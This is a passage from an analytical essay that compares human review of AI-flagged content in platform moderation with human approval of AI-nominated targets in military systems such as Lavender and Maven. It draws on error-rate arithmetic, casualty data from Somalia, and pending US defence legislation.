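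The two sets of results may not conflict, because precision depends on how common violations are. Suppose a model finds 95% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Among a million ordinary tweets, 2,900 of them hateful, it flags about 2,755 hateful tweets and 19,900 others, so its precision is 12%. In a queue of 1,000 reported posts, 300 of them hateful, it flags 285 hateful posts and 14 others, so its precision is 95%. A model can therefore do well as a replacement for reviewers, whose queue has already been narrowed, and badly as a filter for the whole platform.

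Meta's 13% is also an average. In a hypothetical set of 900 easy posts and 100 that depend on context, moderators might get 45 of the easy ones and 30 of the others wrong, while a model gets 27 and 38 wrong. The model would make 65 mistakes instead of 75, or 13% fewer, even though it does worse on the posts that depend on context. Meta has not published figures that would show whether this is happening.

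### Fewer moderators, for better or worse

There is a good case for replacing moderators with these models. Meta plans to use the models for repetitive reviews of graphic content, which would spare people some of the work that made moderators ill. The models don't get tired, and they can apply one written policy to every post, while two moderators may use different personal thresholds. Meta says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Human review was often poor, and a moderator with 20 seconds and no knowledge of local politics can miss context too.

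The opposing case is that some moderators noticed things software did not. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that people protect the public from what automated detection misses. Meta employees have warned that the company is moving too fast, and heise online mentions internal complaints that the models blocked or hid harmless posts. In Tonneau's data, many of the older classifiers' errors came from insults that did not target a protected group, or from tweets that quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it, and in both cases the meaning depends on more than the words.

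Because a model treats every post the same way, one that misclassifies a phrase may remove every post that uses it, while a tired moderator who misreads the phrase removes only a few. The models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online, so they may repeat some of the reviewers' mistakes more consistently.

For clearly written rules and common violations, the evidence now favours using models, with people checking samples and appeals. Willner accepts that highly subjective rules may not suit this method and that performance across languages is hard to test. Cutting experienced moderators is riskiest in those areas. Automation spares workers only in a limited sense if they lose their income, and those who remain are left with harder cases.

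### The same choices in targeting

Armed forces face the same shortage of reviewers but can't use all of the same solutions. The next table compares each choice with what is publicly known about the Israeli and American systems described earlier.

| Choice | What it means in targeting | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Hire | More analysts, lawyers and commanders | Israel had about 300 soldiers in its "target factory"; an American corps instead aimed to do the work of 2,000 people with about 20 |
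| Shorten each review | Fewer sources or a quicker look | Israeli personnel described 20-second checks and a cut from two human sources to one; the IDF says its rules require an individual examination |
| Raise the threshold | Fewer, stronger nominations | No known case; an Israeli officer said the army lowered it when it lacked targets |
| Rank and leave the tail unread | Ignore low-priority nominations | American soldiers rank valid targets, but the army has not said how many go unread |
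| Let software act alone | A strike that no person has approved | Neither military says it does this |

An army can safely leave nominations unread only if an unread nomination never leads to a strike. If a nomination counted as approved unless someone objected within five minutes, software would be acting alone whenever reviewers were overloaded. Leaving nominations unread also carries a military risk, because one of them may be a launcher that later fires. That risk could be fairly low if a few targets account for most of the danger, as a few tweets accounted for most engagement with hate.

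When a platform ranks a post as unimportant, it may leave the post unread, and the post stays up. According to the officers who described Lavender, the army gave junior militants less review but attacked them anyway. This resembles halving the time per flag in the first table, which leaves more wrong approvals than any other option in which people review every flag.

Meta raised its threshold because it thought it was making too many mistakes, whereas the Israeli officer attributed the lower threshold to a shortage of targets. Lowering the threshold for that reason would add weaker nominations to the queue just when commanders want more strikes.

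Platforms are most efficient when they act automatically on items with high scores and have people review the rest. An army that wants a person to approve every strike can't do this. If it also won't hire more reviewers or accept fewer targets, it has to spend less time on each target. Nobody has to announce that choice, and if reviewers end up approving everything, the effect is the same as full automation.

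An army could still let software dismiss weak nominations before anyone reviews them. TechRound reports that Meta's language models already remove posts from the review queue when they classify the posts as harmless with high confidence. A second model could do the same for nominations that rest on an old image or a single phone record, and a person would still have to approve every strike. The model could wrongly dismiss real targets, which can also lead to deaths, so the army would need to check a sample of the dismissed nominations.

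## Does the moderation precedent carry over to targeting?

The comparison between moderators and target reviewers is an argument by analogy. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Both jobs put one person in front of a long list of machine flags, with little time for each.
2. In content moderation, those conditions cause shallow checks, misleading accuracy scores and uneven decisions.
3. Nothing in targeting cancels those causes.
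4. Target review will therefore show the same failures.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it predicts only what kinds of failure will happen, not how often. Even if the argument is sound, it gives no reason to expect an army's reviewers to be wrong as often as Facebook's.

### How alike the two jobs are

The description of one person hurrying through a long list closely fits the officers' account of Lavender. It's hard to say whether it fits the Iran war, because the earlier calculation of review capacity gave anything from 8 seconds to more than four hours per nomination, depending on how many reviewers there were and how many nominations they rejected.

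Jan Egeland, who heads the Norwegian Refugee Council, writes in the foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026) that AI can generate potential targets faster than people can accurately validate them. That is surely true, but analysts come under time pressure only when commanders want to strike a large share of what the software finds. If an army is content to leave 1,000 nominations unread, its analyst can spend all day on one.

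There are signs that American commanders do. Just Security describes a sworn declaration made in June by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer for a lawsuit against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. According to the declaration, Grok had contributed to Maven workflows that helped deploy 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes, though many people could have been working on different targets at once.

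So the first premise probably holds for some target queues and not others. It is most plausible for targets found during the fighting, and least plausible for a headquarters or bridge that planners have studied for years.

### Three failures with different causes

Moderators' work shows all three failures in the second premise, but long lists and short deadlines don't cause all of them.

Time pressure best explains the shallow checks, but the evidence is mostly testimony. Moderators avoided decisions that took extra steps, and Facebook's guidance let them approve some long videos after 15 seconds. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave professional moderators more time and counted how many more mistakes they caught.

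Accuracy scores can mislead because of the arithmetic behind them, whether each approval takes a second or an hour. Inconsistent decisions come mostly from vague rules and personal thresholds. Reddit's volunteer moderators, who have no quota to meet, still disagreed about a considerable share of comments.

Even with the extra time and care that most objections to the comparison cite, a military lawyer still has to decide whether the expected civilian harm is "excessive". Academic experts who answered that question in a survey, without the pressure of combat, did not converge on an answer. Extra time wouldn't correct a misleading score of a reviewer's performance either. Armies don't publish how they score reviewers, or whether they do.

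### Training and lethal stakes

Armies select their officers and can spend years training them, which no contractor does for a moderator. The training covers the law of armed conflict and gives an officer professional grounds for refusing a bad target. It also seems to make people less likely to defer to a machine's mistakes, since West Point cadets switched to an algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as young civilians did.

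This advantage shrinks when an army expands its review staff in a hurry, as the reports of poorly trained troops in Israel's Gaza division suggest. Skills can also fade once software does most of the searching. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) lists gradual deskilling among the risks that current tests of AI models miss, and argues that such tests reveal little about behaviour in a hierarchy under time pressure. Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton have proposed a bill that would require the Pentagon to study when AI improves its people's abilities and when it degrades them. Rank can weaken the advantage too, because a soldier who can't accept the pace usually can't resign as a moderator might.

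The stakes should also make officers more careful. An officer who approves the wrong house may kill a family and could suffer lasting moral injury, whereas a moderator who removes a joke by mistake annoys somebody. The prospect of such harm is probably more likely than anything else to make a person read a file twice. The drone pilots who had permission to fire and held back are modest evidence that high stakes make people more careful.

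Wrongly rejecting a target can also be lethal. If an officer rejects a nomination that is a real rocket launcher, it may kill soldiers the officer knows, so caring about the outcome doesn't always mean demanding more evidence. Organisations also decide which mistakes deserve attention. One Lavender source said that a junior militant did not justify an analyst's time, though a mistaken strike is just as fatal to a man wrongly listed as a junior militant as to one wrongly listed as a commander.

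### Lawyers, commanders and days of preparation

One argument against carrying the precedent over is that a moderator's job resembles only the first look in a long targeting process. A moderator usually decides alone, whereas Global Security Review describes a process in which analysts verify the intelligence on a target, lawyers review it and a commander decides. The US Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, gives commanders final authority over targets and over how much risk to accept. For a planned strike, the analysts, lawyers and commander may have days or months. Roughly 9,000 of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran were not "dynamic" targets, the kind found during the fighting.

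The division of responsibility among the analyst, the lawyer and the commander is probably the best reason to doubt the comparison. But a manual that assigns responsibility for a decision doesn't show how much of the evidence each person looks at. If the lawyer and the commander simply accept the analyst's identification, their approval adds no check on it.

Extra reviewers are of limited use even when each works independently. In the earlier example, 40% of wrong flags have no error visible in the file. A reviewer who notices half of the visible errors lets 70 of every 100 wrong nominations through, and three such reviewers in a row let through about 48. A fourth, fifth and sixth could together remove at most eight more, because the other 40 look correct to everyone who reads the file. Someone who used the extra days to get a new satellite image could do better than all of them.

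Months of preparation and standard procedures did not prevent an American drone strike in Somalia from killing a mother and her child. On 1 April 2018, Qasim Dahir Mohamed passed a truck on the road and saw his sister Luul in the passenger seat with her daughter Mariam on her lap. Soon afterwards, the strike killed Luul and Mariam. An investigation by The Intercept, carried by Sahan Journal, describes months of "target development" before the attack. A Pentagon inquiry acknowledged that a woman and child had died but found that staff had followed standard procedures. There is no indication that AI helped choose the target, and one case can't show how often this happens.

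### Deception, secrecy and permanent mistakes

Moderators also face deliberate deception. Users misspell slurs or speak in code, as the man in the Amharic video did, mostly to make a violation look harmless. An armed group also hides its weapons, but it may want something harmless, such as a plywood launcher, to look like a target so that its enemy wastes a missile. Such decoys add wrong flags and are built to pass inspection. If a decoy stands beside a farmhouse, the strike may also kill the farmer. Opinio Juris also warns that AI models remain vulnerable to manipulation.

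Platforms depend on being able to repair mistakes after review. A strike is permanent, which rules out those repairs, though it doesn't make a reviewer more likely to err. Suppose moderators and officers each receive 100 wrong flags. The moderators catch 50, and successful appeals later reverse 15 of the others, which leaves 35 uncorrected. The officers catch 60, but nobody can reverse the remaining 40. To match the moderators' final result, the officers would have to catch 65.

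Relatives can complain after a strike, though they may wait a long time for an answer. The US military admitted in 2019 that it had killed Luul and Mariam. The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims* reports that their family was still waiting for the Pentagon to contact them about an apology and compensation when a reporter met them in Mogadishu years later. Official reviews sometimes acknowledge many deaths. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon, in a congressionally required review of civilian-harm allegations, accepted that American forces had killed more than 140 civilians in two attacks in Yemen in 2025.

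Outsiders know about moderators' mistakes because workers talked, some of them sued, and European law requires platforms to publish figures. Military secrecy blocks much of this disclosure, and even the people using an AI system may not know how it reached a result. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who calls this combination a "double black box".

The military's own records may not help much either. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent investigated the death, a spokesperson said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If so, the military can't compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI.

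Secrecy also hides the bad nominations that analysts reject, while a destroyed school makes international news. The public evidence could therefore make target review look worse than it is, just as interviews with aggrieved moderators could exaggerate the problems of moderation. An army could correct that impression without identifying any targets by publishing its catch rate, the share of bad nominations that its reviewers reject.

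### Which way the differences point

Some of these differences suggest that human review would work better in targeting than it does in moderation, and others suggest that it would work worse. These are judgements, since nobody has measured most of the effects.

| Difference in targeting | Evidence from moderation is probably | What the difference affects |
|---|---|---|
| Armies select and train officers | Too gloomy, less so for hurriedly trained staff | How many visible errors a reviewer notices |
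| A mistake can kill | Somewhat too gloomy | How carefully a reviewer reads the file |
| Several people and a lawyer examine a target | Too gloomy if each opens the evidence, about right if they rely on one another | How many chances there are to notice an error |
| Planned strikes allow days | Too gloomy for planned strikes, about right for urgent ones | Whether anyone can look for new evidence |
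| Speed is an official goal | About right, because platforms want speed too | How much of the available time reviewers get |
| Public evidence from war is partial | Could be either | How much anyone outside can conclude |
| Opponents deceive sensors | Too hopeful | How many wrong flags arrive, and how convincing they look |
| Nobody can undo a strike | Too hopeful | How many mistakes remain in the end |
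| Secrecy blocks outside checks | Too hopeful | How soon anyone finds a pattern of mistakes |
| The dead can't appeal | Too hopeful | Whether missing facts ever reach the reviewer |

Most of the officers' advantages over moderators apply while they are reviewing a nomination, but most of their disadvantages apply afterwards, when platforms correct some of their mistakes and armies can't. An army could therefore have better reviewers than Facebook and still leave more mistakes uncorrected per 100 wrong flags, as in the example with the 40.

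Training, extra reviewers and more time can all reduce shallow checking, perhaps by a lot, so the claim that nothing in targeting cancels the causes of failure is too strong. But even with all three, reviewers would still have to judge for themselves how much civilian harm is excessive, and a reviewer who approves everything could still get a misleadingly good average score. Uneven decisions and misleading scores are therefore likely even in a slow, well-staffed process, while shallow checking depends much more on how an army runs its queue.

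### The case that software strengthens judgement

Pentagon officials publicly defend Maven mainly by citing its speed and giving assurances that a person always makes the final decision. Supporters outside the Pentagon say more about judgement. Retired General Joseph Votel, who once led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people can. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told the magazine that what matters is whether AI supports or controls the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike.

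Some supporters also claim that these systems might reduce human error, limit civilian harm and improve compliance with the law (summarised in Assaad and Dorsey, 2025, *Designing Lawful Military AI*).

Critics sometimes underrate how much software could help people review targets. Nobody involved in the Minab strike saw an analyst's note about the site, because the systems were not connected. Software that showed such a note, a recent image and the no-strike list on one screen would make more errors visible, even to a hurried reviewer. Saving time can also protect people. The Washington Institute cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

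However, a false warning may make a pilot turn away for nothing, while a wrong nomination may kill people if a reviewer believes it. Deptula's distinction also leaves out the case where the software formally only supports the decision but the reviewer nearly always accepts its answer. An army would have to measure catch rates with and without the software to find out whether this was happening.

### Maven in Somalia, before and after

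In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) used records from Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties, to investigate whether an early version of Maven reduced civilian harm. The Intercept published the investigation at the same time, on 18 November, as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

The military introduced Project Maven's image recognition at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on the project came out this year. Information on which strikes Maven assisted is classified, so Shabibi compared all alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before its introduction with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

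| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated from the rows above) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths reflect a rise in that rate.

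That higher toll could easily be chance. One in seven of 64 strikes means about nine harmed civilians, and one in five of 153 means about 31 did. If the true share had not changed, a gap this large would still appear more than a quarter of the time. A single bad strike can also change the death count substantially.

American policy changed at nearly the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. The designation loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths even without Maven.

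The looser rules preceded Maven by about nine months, so the "before" period already includes some of their effect. In a January 2018 article (archived in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* collection), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's number. Nearly all of that year had passed before Maven arrived.

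The records are uneven too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau originally gathered much of the information from before 2019. If Airwars searched local reports more thoroughly after that, it would have found more deaths even if strikes were killing no more civilians than before. The same page gives a total of 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from declared or likely American actions. The minimum is lower than the 104 deaths in the new analysis, which covers only four years, perhaps because the new analysis also includes strikes that nobody has confirmed as American.

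Official figures can't replace these records. In *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020), The Intercept reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia, where Airwars had counted at least 71. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. Anyone repeating the analysis for the current campaign will therefore have less data.

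Shabibi is therefore right that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but there is no good evidence that it increased harm either. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that AI's role is nearly impossible to isolate while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

The analysis is also a poor test of the comparison with moderators. American forces carried out 153 strikes in two years, or about three every two weeks. Reviewers may have rejected many more nominations, but that pace is far slower than a TikTok moderation queue's. The software was also much cruder than today's. Manson writes that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on drone footage from there.

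Maven's use in Somalia suggests that lethal stakes don't by themselves ensure care. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, and Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". A wrong strike there was as deadly for the people under it as one anywhere else, but it apparently carried less risk for the organisation trying out the software.

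Shabibi also describes one case in which Maven's role is known. During the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, most American surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm labourers going home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

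If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle and a person wrongly treated it as a threat. The detection would count as a success in a test of Maven's accuracy. The decision also came during a raid, when the commander may have had only moments and could hardly have consulted the layers of reviewers who examine a planned strike.

### Congress considers human approval

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

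The notice for the hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses:

- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston

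The witnesses' warning agrees with what moderation suggests, that the value of a person's approval depends on how well they checked. But none of the witnesses represented the Pentagon or Palantir, and some of their organisations had already taken a position. Human Rights Watch (2026) had called in June for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012, last updated in 2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that this wording is so loose that an operator could comply by authorising a recommendation after only scanning it.

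The directive was written for weapons that can select and attack targets, but Lavender and Maven recommend targets to a person. Section 1524 of the House's annual defence bill, which Representative Sara Jacobs championed, would make the Pentagon extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The text quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* explicitly covers target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack.

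The updated policy would have to cover human responsibility and intervention, auditable records, testing, training and risk reduction. It would also have to sort AI systems into categories with different limits. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said a traditional planning staff has built-in checks because its members know different things, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI system weighed the same factors. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, also supported oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved.

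The proposal is not yet law. The House Armed Services Committee advanced the bill in early June (Washington Examiner, *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 22 October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging lawmakers to put strong limits in the final bill. At the start of December Congress had not settled the bill's contents, and negotiators could keep, rewrite or drop section 1524.

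The Senate committee's text has some of the same aims but uses different means. According to Just Security, section 1647 covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It would require commanders or operators to understand the operational context and be able to supervise, intervene in or stop a system's use of force. The bill would also require training in how to question and override an AI system's output, and a central record of failures.

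Several of these measures would help with problems that moderators' work has exposed. Records would let an auditor reconstruct a decision, and training might make it easier for a junior analyst to say no. But Just Security found that the legislation proposed by the summer did not address the pace or scale of AI-enabled operations or specify how much time and information a reviewer needs. An army could train its analysts well, keep perfect records and give every analyst a way to reject a nomination, and still allow only 20 seconds for each review.
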